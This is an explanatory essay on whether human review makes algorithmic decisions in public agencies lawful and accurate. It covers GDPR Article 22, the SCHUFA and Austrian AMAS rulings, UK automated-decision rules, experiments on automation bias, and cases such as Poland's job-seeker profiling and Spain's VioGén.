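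The ICO also wanted reviewers to be confident that nobody would penalise them for overriding the system, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019). If reviewers routinely agreed with the output and could not show that they had genuinely assessed it, their decisions might count as solely automated.

The caseworker's agency would struggle to provide that evidence. She writes a reason only when she disagrees, so the agency has records for the few files where her involvement is obvious and none for the other 95 or more. She may also be penalized for overriding too often if her manager treats a missed target as poor performance.

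### When the score is the decision

The 2023 judgment was *Case C-634/21 OQ v. Land Hessen (CJEU)*, usually called *SCHUFA* after the German credit agency involved. A bank had refused an applicant a loan after receiving a score from SCHUFA, and the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated it. SCHUFA outlined its method but kept the weights secret, and added that its customers made the actual decisions.

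The court held that SCHUFA's calculation was itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to make a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The judges also reasoned that counting only the bank's refusal as a decision would leave a gap in protection. SCHUFA would owe no explanation because it had decided nothing, and the bank could not give one because it did not know how the score worked.

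This greatly weakens the defence that a human made the final decision. A loan officer may have full authority to ignore a score, but if she rarely does, the automated decision was made before she opened the file. Her authority then matters only as evidence of how much the bank relies on the score.

The court did not quantify "strongly". A high rate of agreement is not enough to show that reviewers rely strongly on a system. If the system is right about 95 files in 100, a perfect reviewer who never looked at its recommendations would still agree with it 95 times. To measure reliance, an agency would have to find out whether changing the recommendation changes reviewers' answers.

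In the caseworker's agency, however, the timetable is some evidence. She has time to override only five recommendations in 100, so at least 95 outcomes will match what the system recommended, whatever she thinks. If she would have rejected ten, the agency is relying on the system against her judgment in the other five. A claimant's lawyer could establish this limit from staffing records, without finding out what she thought about any particular file.

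The regulators' test and the *SCHUFA* test can give different answers because the regulators' test depends on how well the person reviewed the file, while the *SCHUFA* test depends on how much the score influenced the result. For example, a reviewer who rejected one recommendation in three at random would not be drawing strongly on the score, but her review would still not be meaningful.

*SCHUFA* may also apply to software used earlier in a case. Mike argues that a series of automated steps can together amount to an automated decision, and that it matters whether a flag changes someone's standing within a system. In the British trial, a model selects benefit claims for review. Selection alone might not affect a claimant seriously enough for Article 22 to apply. She would have a much better argument that it applies if the agency suspended her payments during the review, or kept the flag on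 her record and used it against later claims.

### The Austrian job-seeker algorithm

Austria's courts applied these ideas to a public agency in a dispute that lasted more than five years. In 2016, the Public Employment Service (AMS) began developing the Labour Market Opportunities Assistance System (AMAS) to estimate people's chances of finding work. The system used ten kinds of data, including age, gender, health problems, caring duties and previous employment, to calculate the probability that someone would work for a certain number of days within a set period. It then placed the person in a group with high, medium or low chances.

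The AMS planned to give the most support to people with medium chances, according to VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*. PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22* reports that people in the lowest group could still get 90–95% of support measures, but not expensive specialised training. An adviser would discuss the result with the job seeker and make the final choice of group. The AMS started a pilot at the end of 2018 and intended to make AMAS compulsory for advisers from January 2021.

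In August 2020 Austria's data protection authority banned the system from that date unless the AMS found a suitable legal basis for it. The authority thought the law did not authorise this kind of profiling clearly enough. It also considered AMAS an automated decision under Article 22. It accepted that internal guidelines left the final decision to advisers, but noted that these guidelines did not bind the AMS and that nobody could review whether it followed them, so some advisers might rely on the score alone.

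The Federal Administrative Court overturned the ban that December. It interpreted Article 22 as covering only decisions made without any human intervention, and pointed to the AMS's guidelines and training. The authority had argued that shorter consultations would lead advisers to adopt the score routinely. The court considered this a question of whether the AMS would make its staff follow the rules, which was outside the case. Under that approach, the caseworker's four minutes would not matter, because she formally makes the final decision.

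The authority appealed to Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, which waited for the *SCHUFA* judgment and ruled two weeks after it. Its decision, *Ro 2021/04/0010-11* (2023), rejected the lower court's reasoning. The judges pointed out that a bank also made the final decision in *SCHUFA*, and that a possibly "purely formal" separation between the score and the later decision does not take the score outside Article 22. Training and instructions might justify the conclusion that advisers did not rely exclusively on AMAS, but they did not rule out that AMAS was decisive.

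The ruling extended *SCHUFA* to scores produced by the organisation that uses them. The Court of Justice had been concerned about a score that passed from one organisation to another, leaving the applicant with nobody who could explain it. The AMS produced its own score and could have explained it to job seekers, but the Verwaltungsgerichtshof applied the same rule without discussing this difference. Applying the same rule seems sensible, since otherwise an agency could avoid *SCHUFA* by building its own tool instead of buying scores.

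The Verwaltungsgerichtshof did not decide whether AMAS counted as automated decision-making, because the lower court had not established what procedure the AMS planned for using the score, what else advisers would consider, or how much weight those other factors would carry. The answer could determine whether the AMS could use the system at all. The court thought existing law was clear enough to let the AMS process the data, but saw nothing in the AMS's statute that authorised automated decisions.

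### What the court accepted in 2025

On 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court again ruled for the AMS. PPC Land reports that it relied on several features of the system:

- Advisers received training in assessing a person's prospects independently, including factors the model ignored, such as motivation, debt and housing.
- They always interviewed the job seeker before making an assessment.
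- They could correct the computer's value, and had to do so if their own assessment differed. The software could not later overwrite a correction.
- They could see an explanation of each classification and ask a designated colleague to check one that looked wrong.
- The AMS could monitor corrections and intervene if an adviser routinely accepted the computer's values.
- Job seekers could complain to an ombudsman at each office, and advisers had to document any disagreement with them.

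This is much better than a signature line on a form. An interview is particularly useful because it can reveal information missing from the data. The monitoring also partly addresses the authority's 2020 complaint that nobody could tell whether advisers followed the guidelines.

But these are mostly facts about how the AMS designed the process. The authority had cited expert reports suggesting that people tend to adopt an algorithm's recommendations. The court answered that there were "no indications" that advisers "would nevertheless use AMAS as a decisive factor", given the guidelines and controls. This is a prediction about how advisers would behave, and PPC Land's detailed account of the ruling includes no figures on how often advisers in the pilot had changed a value, or whether their changes were right.

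Such figures may no longer have existed. AMAS never entered national use, and Johannes Kopf, the head of the AMS, said the ban had forced it to delete everything connected with the project in autumn 2020. PPC Land reports that a voluntary pilot continued, which is hard to reconcile with Kopf's account. Because the system had been switched off for almost five years, the court's finding of no sign of misuse provides little evidence of how people would use it.

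The court's approach has a reasonable defence. The authority had banned AMAS before its national launch, and no agency could get a new system approved if only observed behaviour could prove real discretion. But the GDPR requires an organisation to demonstrate that it complies, and accepting "no indications" of misuse comes close to making the regulator prove that advisers would misuse the system. The court could have lifted the ban but left open how far advisers rely on the system in practice until the AMS had figures from a limited launch.

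People may also simplify the ruling as they repeat it. Mueller, in *Transparenz und Informationsrechte*, a presentation on information rights, summarises it in two points: AMS staff made the final decision, and they could depart from the value the computer produced. Those are roughly the facts that the Verwaltungsgerichtshof found insufficient in 2023. An agency that copied those two features without the interviews and monitoring would be taking a considerable risk.

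Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) notes that the authority could still bring an extraordinary appeal. The AMS will not revive AMAS in any case. Kopf put the lost development work at around €2.5 million and said that anyone building such a system today would probably use AI instead of the statistical method used then.

The benefits caseworker has the same formal powers as an AMS adviser, but she never meets the claimant. She also has to justify departing from the system, while AMS advisers had a duty to depart from it when they disagreed. If her agency trained her well and monitored her decisions, the Austrian court might still accept the arrangement. The agency would find it harder to defend once the system was in use, because the authority could then ask for the staffing records.

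### Britain's new rules

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. The new articles have applied since 5 February 2026 and are not retroactive, according to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. *SCHUFA*, which the Court of Justice decided after Brexit, does not bind British courts.

Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The consequences are milder than in the EU. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* quotes the ICO as describing a change from a prohibition with exceptions to "a right of challenge with safeguards". Under Article 22C, an organisation that automates a significant decision must tell the person, let her give her side and contest the decision, and provide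 human intervention.

Article 22B keeps tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive information, such as health data, so a disability benefits agency would normally need both a law that requires or authorises the automation and a substantial public interest. Article 22D lets ministers make regulations on what counts as meaningful human involvement. Since government departments are major users of these tools, a minister could loosen a test that the minister's own department finds inconvenient, though Parliament would have to approve the regulations.

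Section 50A of the Data Protection Act, *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), sets separate rules for police law enforcement work. It defines a solely automated decision in the same way, but a legal effect counts only if it is adverse. A police employee who spent four minutes on each file would therefore face the same test of involvement only when a decision went against someone.

The ICO published draft guidance on 31 March 2026. ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), which uses "ADM" for automated decision-making, has five criteria for the person involved. She should:

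- review the decision at a point when this can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change it;
- have enough training to understand how the system works, its limits and its risks;
- take account of the data and factors behind the decision.

The reviewer should meet these criteria for every decision about a person. Spot checks are not enough, because unchecked files have no human involvement. The review must come before the decision takes effect, so a later appeal does not count. The organisation should keep a record of what the reviewer did.

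The caseworker has the discretion and authority, at least on paper. Whether she can take account of the data depends on the file. Four minutes may be enough to compare one payslip with one declaration, but not to work through a year of irregular wages from three employers. Her decisions could therefore be human in simple cases and automated in complicated ones, where errors are more likely. A claimant could not tell from the decision letter which kind of decision she had received.

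According to the draft, designing a system does not count as involvement in its decisions because the design comes long before any individual case. Yet when software merely applies a simple rule, such as which payment cards a shop accepts, the ICO regards the person who set the rule as having made the decision, so the draft does not count it as automated.

This could leave a gap for coded rules, even though a simple rule can do as much harm as a complicated model. An agency with a scheme like Robodebt might argue that its software only divided a year's income by 26, as a manager had specified. The better answer is that the software used personal data to work out what someone had earned and owed, which is more than accepting or rejecting a card. But the draft does not make this distinction clear.

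The consultation closed on 29 May, and the law firm Hogan Lovells (2026) expected the final guidance that summer. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) was still a draft in June, and it is unclear whether the ICO has since finalised it, so the criteria may change. The ICO also plans a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions.

### The proposed change in the EU

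In November 2025 the European Commission proposed its own changes to Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify the EU's digital laws. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal would move away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The Commission's text kept the same three grounds for automation but presented them as cases in which it is permitted. It also specified that a company could rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision.

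That clarification would do little for a benefits agency, which has no contract with its claimants. Replacing the ban with permission could matter more, because the Court of Justice treated Article 22 as a prohibition when it interpreted "decision" broadly in *SCHUFA*. A lawyer might argue that the new wording justifies reading "decision" more narrowly.

The change may not happen, because a draft compromise among the member states dropped it, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*. That draft does not bind the European Parliament, whose *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* showed the package still under consideration in spring 2026. The current Article 22 applies unless the Parliament and the member states agree to change it. The EU's AI Act has separate rules on human oversight, but complying with them would not by itself make an automated decision lawful under the GDPR.

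### Why agencies call a tool "decision support"

All of these tests depend on someone examining how an organisation uses its tool, and in practice the organisation itself usually does so first. ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft assessment of the guidance's likely effects, cites a survey in which only 1% of British businesses handling digital personal data reported automated decision-making. The ICO notes that many organisations classify their systems as "AI-enabled analytics" or "decision support" instead. It infers that the true figure is low because many systems retain some human involvement.

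The ICO's own research on recruitment gives a reason to doubt this. *Meaningful human involvement* reports that most employers thought their tools only supported decisions, because hiring managers looked at the scores and chose whom to advance, but the evidence indicated that these employers were making solely automated decisions. In one case study, a manager can see every candidate's answers and has been trained to review all the scores, but concentrates on candidates marked green and only glances at those marked red before rejecting them. The ICO considers those rejections automated, even though the manager clicked the button.

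The employers may have believed their tools were only decision support, since they had told managers to review the scores. But an organisation has a reason not to check how its staff use a tool. Calling the tool decision support lets it avoid the duties that come with automated decisions, and the people affected may never receive the information they would need to dispute that label. The ICO found the problem only because it examined how employers used the tools. In the public sector, the same label could cover both an agency whose staff read every file and one whose staff approve every recommendation.

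A reviewer is therefore valuable to an agency even if she corrects nothing, as long as her presence is enough for human involvement to be labelled meaningful. The agency has an incentive to give her just enough time and authority to look convincing. It also has a reason not to record how long each file was open, because those records could expose the arrangement.

The EU's stricter rule strengthens this incentive. If the caseworker's agency were in an EU country and admitted that her decisions were automated, it would need a law authorising them. Without one, it would have to stop using the system this way or give her enough time to judge the files herself. A British agency could admit the same thing and continue, as long as it met any extra conditions for sensitive data, told claimants that software had made the decision and let them challenge it before a person. Britain's rule may therefore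 lead agencies to label decisions more honestly, but it also lets them automate more decisions. A claimant whose payment was stopped by mistake would still have to notice the error and ask for the human review that the caseworker had no time to do.

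## Experiments on whether people can review automated advice

More time helps a reviewer only if she can tell a wrong recommendation from a right one. Suppose a tool flags 1,000 benefit claims as breaking a rule, 400 of them wrongly, and reviewers catch 25% of the wrong flags but mistakenly reverse 5% of the right ones. They override 130 flags (13%), of which 100 were wrong and 30 were right. Of the 870 flags they confirm, 300 (34%) are wrong.

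The general formula is:

override rate = (1 − *p*)*c* + *pf*

Here *p* is the share of flags that are right, *c* is the catch rate (the share of wrong flags that reviewers correct) and *f* is the share of right flags that they reverse. An agency can count overrides from its own records, but it cannot work out *c* or *f* from the total, because very different values of *c* and *f* can produce the same total.

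| Wrong flags in 1,000 | Catch rate | Right flags reversed | Overrides | Wrong flags among the 870 confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 25% | 5% | 130 | 300 (34%) |
| 100 | 85% | 5% | 130 | 15 (2%) |
| 400 | 13% | 13% | 130 | 348 (40%) |

The reviewers in the last row do no better than chance, since the flags they confirm are wrong as often as the flags they were given. A low override rate is also hard to interpret, because it can result from careful reviewers using an excellent tool or careless reviewers using a poor one.

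Experimenters can measure the catch rate only if they know which outputs were wrong, and they often do because they choose the advice themselves. They can then test what *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) calls appropriate reliance, the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. In the formula, a reviewer with this ability has a high *c* and a low *f*. Both rates are zero for a reviewer who accepts all advice and 100% for one who rejects it all.

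### Three Dutch experiments

In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022) tested for automation bias and selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. Participants played members of a Dutch school board that had hired three teachers for a trial period and could keep only two. For each teacher, they saw a short written evaluation from a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted future performance. The researchers told all participants that the scores were 95% accurate, but told some that an algorithm had produced them and others that consultants had.

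The score and the evaluation always conflicted. The teacher with the lowest score had a good or mixed evaluation, and a colleague had the bad one. In the second and third studies, the lowest-scoring teacher had a Moroccan surname for some participants and a Dutch one for others. The table gives the share of participants who followed the score and let that teacher go. The surname columns cover only participants of Dutch descent.

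| Participants | Score from algorithm | Score from consultants | Dutch surname | Moroccan surname |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 605 citizens, February 2020 | 11.5% | 11.9% | – | – |
| 904 citizens, March 2020 | 10.8% | 9.5% | 8.6% | 12.3% |
| 1,345 civil servants, February 2021 | 4.8% | 8.6% | 8.3% | 5.0% |

None of the studies found automation bias. The civil servants were significantly less likely to follow advice from the algorithm than advice from the consultants. They answered the survey weeks after the Dutch government had resigned over the childcare benefits affair, in which tax officials had relied on a discriminatory algorithm. Among civil servants who had not known that public bodies used algorithms, the gap was smaller and not statistically significant.

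The evidence of selective adherence is mixed. Citizens were more likely to let the teacher go if she had a Moroccan surname, but this was statistically significant only on a one-sided test (*p* = 0.04; two-sided *p* = 0.08). Most of the difference came from participants who thought consultants had produced the score, of whom 12.9% let her go when she had a Moroccan surname and 6.2% when she did not. Among those who thought an algorithm had produced it, the figures were 11.6% and 10.6%, but the contrast between the two groups could be due to chance. Civil servants treated the teacher with the Moroccan surname more leniently. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made the civil servants alert to discrimination, but accept that these participants may have wanted to appear unprejudiced to a survey panel with links to the government.

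These results are reassuring about whether people blindly obey automated advice, but they do not show that the participants reviewed it well. The teachers were invented and had no later careers, so no choice was right or wrong, and there is no way to measure how often participants caught bad advice. About nine in ten participants did not follow the score, although anyone who took the 95% figure seriously had a good reason to follow it.

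### Experiments in which bad advice did harm

Caseworkers did much worse in a test of chatbot advice on food-assistance rules. Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, recruited 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles nonprofits that help people apply for benefits. Each answered 45 multiple-choice questions about California's rules, based on mistakes government staff commonly make. A control group of 31 worked alone. The other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion with every question, and the researchers controlled how many suggestions were wrong.

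On the 35 questions that some participants saw with a wrong suggestion, caseworkers without suggestions were right 38% of the time. A correct suggestion raised accuracy to 73%, and a wrong one lowered it to 18.5%. On easy questions, a wrong suggestion cut accuracy from 75% to about 30%. This drop suggests that many people gave up an answer they would otherwise have got right, though its size is uncertain because the easy group had only four questions.

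The caseworkers could not tell accurate chatbots from inaccurate ones. Their estimates of a chatbot's accuracy were almost unrelated to its actual accuracy (a correlation of 0.04), and they agreed with poor chatbots about as often as with excellent ones. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) describes a similar pattern in people searching for information with a chatbot. People who trusted the chatbot more did better when its first answer was right and worse when it was wrong.

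Psychologists found over-reliance long before language models. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes a flight simulation in which students had a computer aid that gave correct instructions 94% of the time. Six times, the aid gave an instruction that contradicted their other instruments, which they had learned were always accurate. On average, they followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions and so caught about 35% of them, even though they underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing that it was right about 82% of the time. Students with the aid still responded correctly to more events overall than students without it, 89 out of 100 compared with 84.

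The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first had 528 people in Italy and Germany add up numbers and decide how much of a loan to repay. In 2023, 1,411 personnel and banking professionals then chose one person from each of 12 pairs as an employee or borrower, and earned more if the person they picked had done more sums or repaid more. A third of the professionals chose without AI grades. The rest saw grades from either a "fair" AI, which ignored gender and nationality, or a "generic" one, which strongly favoured men and also favoured Germans.

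The professionals followed the two systems equally often. Even when the AI clearly preferred one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, an unwillingness to use a machine's advice. The advice still changed who was chosen. Professionals working alone somewhat favoured women, but those using the fair AI favoured neither sex, and those using the generic AI favoured men.

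A weak influence can have this effect if it always pushes in the same direction while people's reasons for disagreeing vary from case to case. Reviewers who rejected 45% of a tool's recommendations would still let some of its bias through if they rejected fair and unfair recommendations at the same rate, though their agency would probably think them vigilant. The professionals' own preferences influenced their choices about as much with an AI as without one, so there was no sign that the advice strengthened their prejudices.

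### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as automation bias. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's Dutch study compared an algorithm's advice with a human expert's, while Gosciak and colleagues' Los Angeles study compared a chatbot's advice with none. If wrong advice from a chatbot misleads caseworkers as much as wrong advice from a colleague, the Dutch test would show no bias and the Los Angeles test would show a large one. The Dutch comparison is more relevant to an agency that is replacing human advisers with software, and the Los Angeles comparison to one that is giving software to staff who used to decide alone.

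The experiments also differ in how easily participants could see that the advice was wrong. On the imaginary school board, the contrary evidence was a few words in the same table as the score. The Los Angeles caseworkers had to rely on memory because the researchers asked them not to look anything up. HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a University of Washington hiring experiment in which people's choices mirrored the AI's bias. The qualified candidates had equal credentials, so nothing in their files showed that a biased suggestion was wrong.

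Skitka's students did have reliable instruments, but they also had to keep a moving target centred with a joystick. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises research in which people were especially likely to skip checks when they had a lot to attend to, and adds that a language model's fluent explanations make its advice more credible. The situation of a caseworker with four minutes for each file is closer to the students' than to the school board's.

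Experience with a tool may also affect how much people defer to it. The Dutch participants made one decision and never learned whether the score was right, whereas Skitka's students dealt with 100 events and saw the aid succeed at most of them. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review that found people make more automation-bias errors when an aid is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc likewise expect that officials could become more deferential as they get used to reliable systems. A single survey question therefore probably understates the risk from a tool that has been right for months.

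Training might help, though the evidence is limited. Kahn and colleagues gave 236 cadets at the US Military Academy a target-identification task and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The cadets, who had studied how to work with AI, were less prone to over-rely on it. But they also differed from the public in other ways, and fewer than half of those invited took part.

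Most of this research uses artificial tasks, as *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out. The results are good evidence that people can fail to notice bad advice, but they do not show how often a particular agency's reviewers catch it. The agency could measure this by adding some old files with known errors to its reviewers' normal work.

### Accountability

If reviewers expect to answer for their mistakes, they may check more carefully. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), again with students in a flight simulation. Making participants accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions reduced automation bias. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the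 time. Students made more mistakes with the less reliable aid, except when they were held accountable.

The effect was harder to reproduce with professionals. When Mosier, Skitka and colleagues imposed similar demands on airline pilots, the pilots' performance did not change significantly. However, pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation double-checked it more and made fewer errors. The researchers noticed this only afterwards, and careful pilots may simply be more likely to say they feel accountable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that the size of automation bias appears to vary with accountability, the task and the interface.

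Adding a signature line may therefore do little for officials who already know that their names are on the letters. The effect of accountability also depends on what people must answer for. In the 2000 study, it worked when they had to answer for their accuracy or overall performance. A manager who checks only how many files each reviewer has closed applies a different kind of pressure.

In the same research programme, Skitka and colleagues found in *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000) that pairs were as likely as individuals to follow a wrong instruction from the aid or miss a problem it had not announced. This is consistent with the bystander experiments, which raised doubt about whether two checks catch twice as much as one. Training that described automation bias reduced how often people followed wrong instructions, but not how often they missed unannounced problems.

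### Explanations and warnings

Many guidelines are based on the assumption that reviewers will catch more errors if they can see an explanation of the tool's output. In the Joint Research Centre experiment, professionals could see how the AI had graded each characteristic, including gender. The researchers also told those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, but its bias still affected their choices. The explanations were clearly not enough to prevent this. Everyone who used the AI received them, so the experiment could not test whether they helped at all.

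Explanations reduce over-reliance only if they make checking the advice easier or more worthwhile than trusting it, according to research that *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) summarises. In the experiments, people used a simulated AI to find their way out of a maze. How much they over-relied on it depended on how hard its advice was to check and on the reward for being right.

This suggests that the form of the explanation matters a lot for compliance judgments. A reviewer, like a claimant, can check a specific wage entry much faster than a bare finding of undeclared earnings. Gosciak and colleagues suggest having chatbots quote the relevant policy word for word, and they are studying whether this improves accuracy. Earlier work found that citations increase people's trust, which would be harmful if reviewers relied on citations without opening them.

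Gosciak and colleagues found little evidence in earlier research that general warnings about a tool's limits work, and they caution that such warnings might also make people distrust correct advice. In the formula, a warning can raise both *c* and *f*. An agency would then see more overrides and might conclude that review had improved.

### Judging before seeing the advice

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) distinguishes explaining a system from making its users consider the evidence for themselves. One way to do the latter is "cognitive forcing", which interrupts the habit of accepting an answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three versions in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), one of which made people decide before they saw the AI's suggestion. Together, the three versions reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did. But people gave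 the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, so an agency that lets staff choose their favorite interface may get the least effective one.

In Kahn and colleagues' experiment, the cadets and members of the public also made their own identification before they saw any advice. Because everyone did so, the experiment cannot show whether that order mattered.

Asking for an initial judgment also gives the agency a record of how the tool changes people's minds. If a reviewer first decides to continue a payment, then changes her answer after seeing a recommendation to stop it, a court or an auditor has direct evidence that she relied on the tool. But the tool saves little time if reviewers first assess every file themselves, so the method is more practical for serious decisions or a random sample. No randomised trial appears to have tested any of these remedies with officials reviewing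 a language model's compliance judgments in real cases.

### The case for deference

If the tool is more accurate than the reviewer, her corrections can make the results worse. Review reduces the number of errors only if (1 − *p*)*c* is greater than *pf*. The reviewers in the opening example met this condition, correcting 100 wrong flags and reversing 30 right ones. Suppose the agency replaces the tool with one that is right 95% of the time, and the reviewers still catch 25% of wrong flags and reverse 5% of right ones. In 10,000 cases, they would correct 125 errors and create 475. These reviewers would do more harm than good with any tool that is right more than about 83% of the time.

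The Los Angeles caseworkers averaged only 76% accuracy with chatbots that were right 96–100% of the time, though they could have scored at least 96% by copying every suggestion. Their accuracy kept up with the chatbot's up to about 80%, but fell behind that of more accurate chatbots. Most of the European professionals would also have earned significantly more by always following the AI.

Unaided officials are a fairly low standard of comparison. *Man and machine* (2026) reviews experiments in which judges were susceptible to anchoring, the pull of an irrelevant starting number, and studies of asylum judges who reached very different results on randomly assigned cases. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang examined real bail decisions and found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10% did better.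 Findings like these support the researcher Ben Green's criticism of policies that rely on human oversight to make algorithms safe.

But counting errors treats them all as equally bad. If a flag stops someone's benefits, correcting a wrong flag saves a household's income, while reversing a right one costs the state some money. In the example with 10,000 cases, review prevents 125 wrongful stoppages but causes 475 wrongful payments. Review is still worthwhile if a wrongful stoppage is more than 3.8 times as harmful as a wrongful payment. A legislature could reasonably think it is, at least where payments are small and families depend on them.

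A field trial in child protection also suggests that people can add something to an accurate tool. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, studied 4,681 children reported to a US child-protection agency. Teams of about five social workers decided which families to investigate. For randomly selected reports, they could consult a score from 1 to 20 that predicted from past records how likely the child was to enter foster care. Later hospital admissions for injury fell by 21% when teams had the tool, although they did not investigate more families.

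The teams did not simply investigate the children with the highest scores. Their discussion notes suggest that the score helped them concentrate on things it did not cover, such as recent changes in the family. Among children whom the teams decided not to investigate but who had, or would have had, the top score, later harm was well above average without the tool and little more than average with it. The difference falls just short of the usual standard of statistical significance, but it suggests that the teams usually had good reasons for disagreeing with a high score.

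The law did not allow a test of the algorithm alone, so Grimon and Mills estimated its results under assumptions that favoured it. Workers with the tool did at least as well as this estimate. Using the algorithm alone would also have led to more investigations of Hispanic and low-income families, with no sign that this would have reduced harm to their children.

Three differences between this trial and the Los Angeles experiment probably explain much of the contrast. The social workers had information that the tool lacked, discussed each case together, and received a score from the tool instead of an answer to accept or reject. Many reviewers of compliance judgments work alone and see the same file as the tool.

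### What review is still for

The argument for deferring to a more accurate tool is strongest when a reviewer reassesses the same evidence, and much weaker when she can find out something new. In the fostering case, a phone call to the charity would have been more useful than a second opinion on whether the payments looked like wages. Professionals in the Joint Research Centre's interviews asked for clearer guidance on when to override. A sensible rule would be to override a tool because of a specific fact or legal point it did not account for, and to write down that reason.

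Review also has to cover cases that the tool passes over. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) points out that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers, however competent the reviewers are. Someone whom the tool wrongly clears, or fails to offer a benefit, may never appear in their queue. In Skitka's experiment, students whose aid failed to announce six events missed an average of 2.44 of them, while students with no aid missed only 0.18. Relying on a tool to flag problems can therefore make people worse at noticing them on their own.

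Greater accuracy does not determine who has the legal authority to decide, either. A tool that predicts past refusals very well has not exercised the discretion a statute gives an official. Claimants also need an official who can hear their side and explain the result.

Finally, an agency cannot know that it should defer to the tool until it has measured the tool's accuracy on the agency's own cases. To do that, staff have to decide a random sample of files, including unflagged ones, without seeing the tool's answer, and then investigate any case where their decision differs from the tool's. The agency has to repeat this when the law, the claimants or the software changes. It would learn more about the tool from a few hundred files that staff examine thoroughly than from thousands of hurried approvals.

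## What happened when agencies added human review

Few agencies have measured what share of the tool's errors their reviewers catch, and most can report only how often reviewers override it. An agency's records are more informative when combined with other information about the tool, such as a sudden change in its advice, a fault that distorted its scores, or what later happened to the people it assessed.

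### Reviewers who almost always agreed

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three groups. A counsellor interviewed each person and picked answers from fixed lists. The question about the main obstacle to finding work had 22 possible answers, according to *Profiling the unemployed*. The software scored the answers and used the score to assign each person a "profile". The 65% of people in Profile II had access to the widest range of training and job schemes. The 33% in Profile III did not have to look for work but could not get most of that help.

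Counsellors could change the profile but did so in 0.58% of cases, according to official figures publicised by the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group. Observers blamed counsellors' lack of time, fear of how supervisors would react and belief that the computer was objective.

Unemployed people could do little to help catch a counsellor's mistakes. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* reports that the ministry advised counsellors to hide the questionnaire and its standard answers from them to prevent cheating. Someone whose counsellor had ticked the wrong obstacle would probably never find out.

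The 0.58% may understate how often counsellors disagreed. A counsellor who expected an unsuitable profile could choose different answers, and no override would be recorded. Others may have seen little point in correcting a profile, since places on schemes were scarce. In 2011, less than 13% of registered unemployed people got onto any scheme.

*How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025) found that policy, the organisation, professionalism and the technology all affected how Polish staff oversaw the tool, so automation bias explains their behaviour at most in part. Nobody seems to have measured how many profiles were wrong. Poland's state auditors criticised the system in 2018, and the government withdrew it after the Constitutional Tribunal ruled against it on procedural grounds.

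When a woman in Spain reports violence by a partner or former partner, a police officer fills in a 35-question form. A system called VioGén weighs the answers and sets a risk level, which police use to decide how much protection to give her. Higher levels bring patrols and monitoring of the abuser, while lower ones bring mainly follow-up calls. A 2014 study found that officers left VioGén's risk level unchanged in 95% of cases, according to *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (Eticas, 2022). Officials gave about the same figure in *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (The Star, 2024), a reprint of a New York Times investigation.

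Under Ministerio del Interior's *Instrucción 1/2025, de la Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad* (2025), in force since June 2025, officers can raise the risk level that VioGén assigns but cannot lower it. The officer still makes the final decision, whether or not she agrees with the system, so an officer who thinks the level is too high is formally responsible for a decision she has no power to change. The restriction has a good reason, because a level that is too low can lead to a death. But a level that is too high takes patrols away from somebody else. Eticas notes that the designers set the cut-offs partly to match the resources available.

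The Times examined judicial reports on 98 women whose partners or former partners killed them after VioGén had scored them. The system had rated 55 of them at negligible or low risk. The scores still had some predictive value, because women rated at medium risk or above accounted for 43 of the 98 deaths but only 6% of active cases in 2015 and 13% in 2021. The ministry points out that some killings happened more than a year after the first assessment and that others involved a different partner. A low rating also did not guarantee safety, since about 14% of women who received one reported further harm. Still, officers can raise a rating that is too low, which is the only kind of error they can correct.

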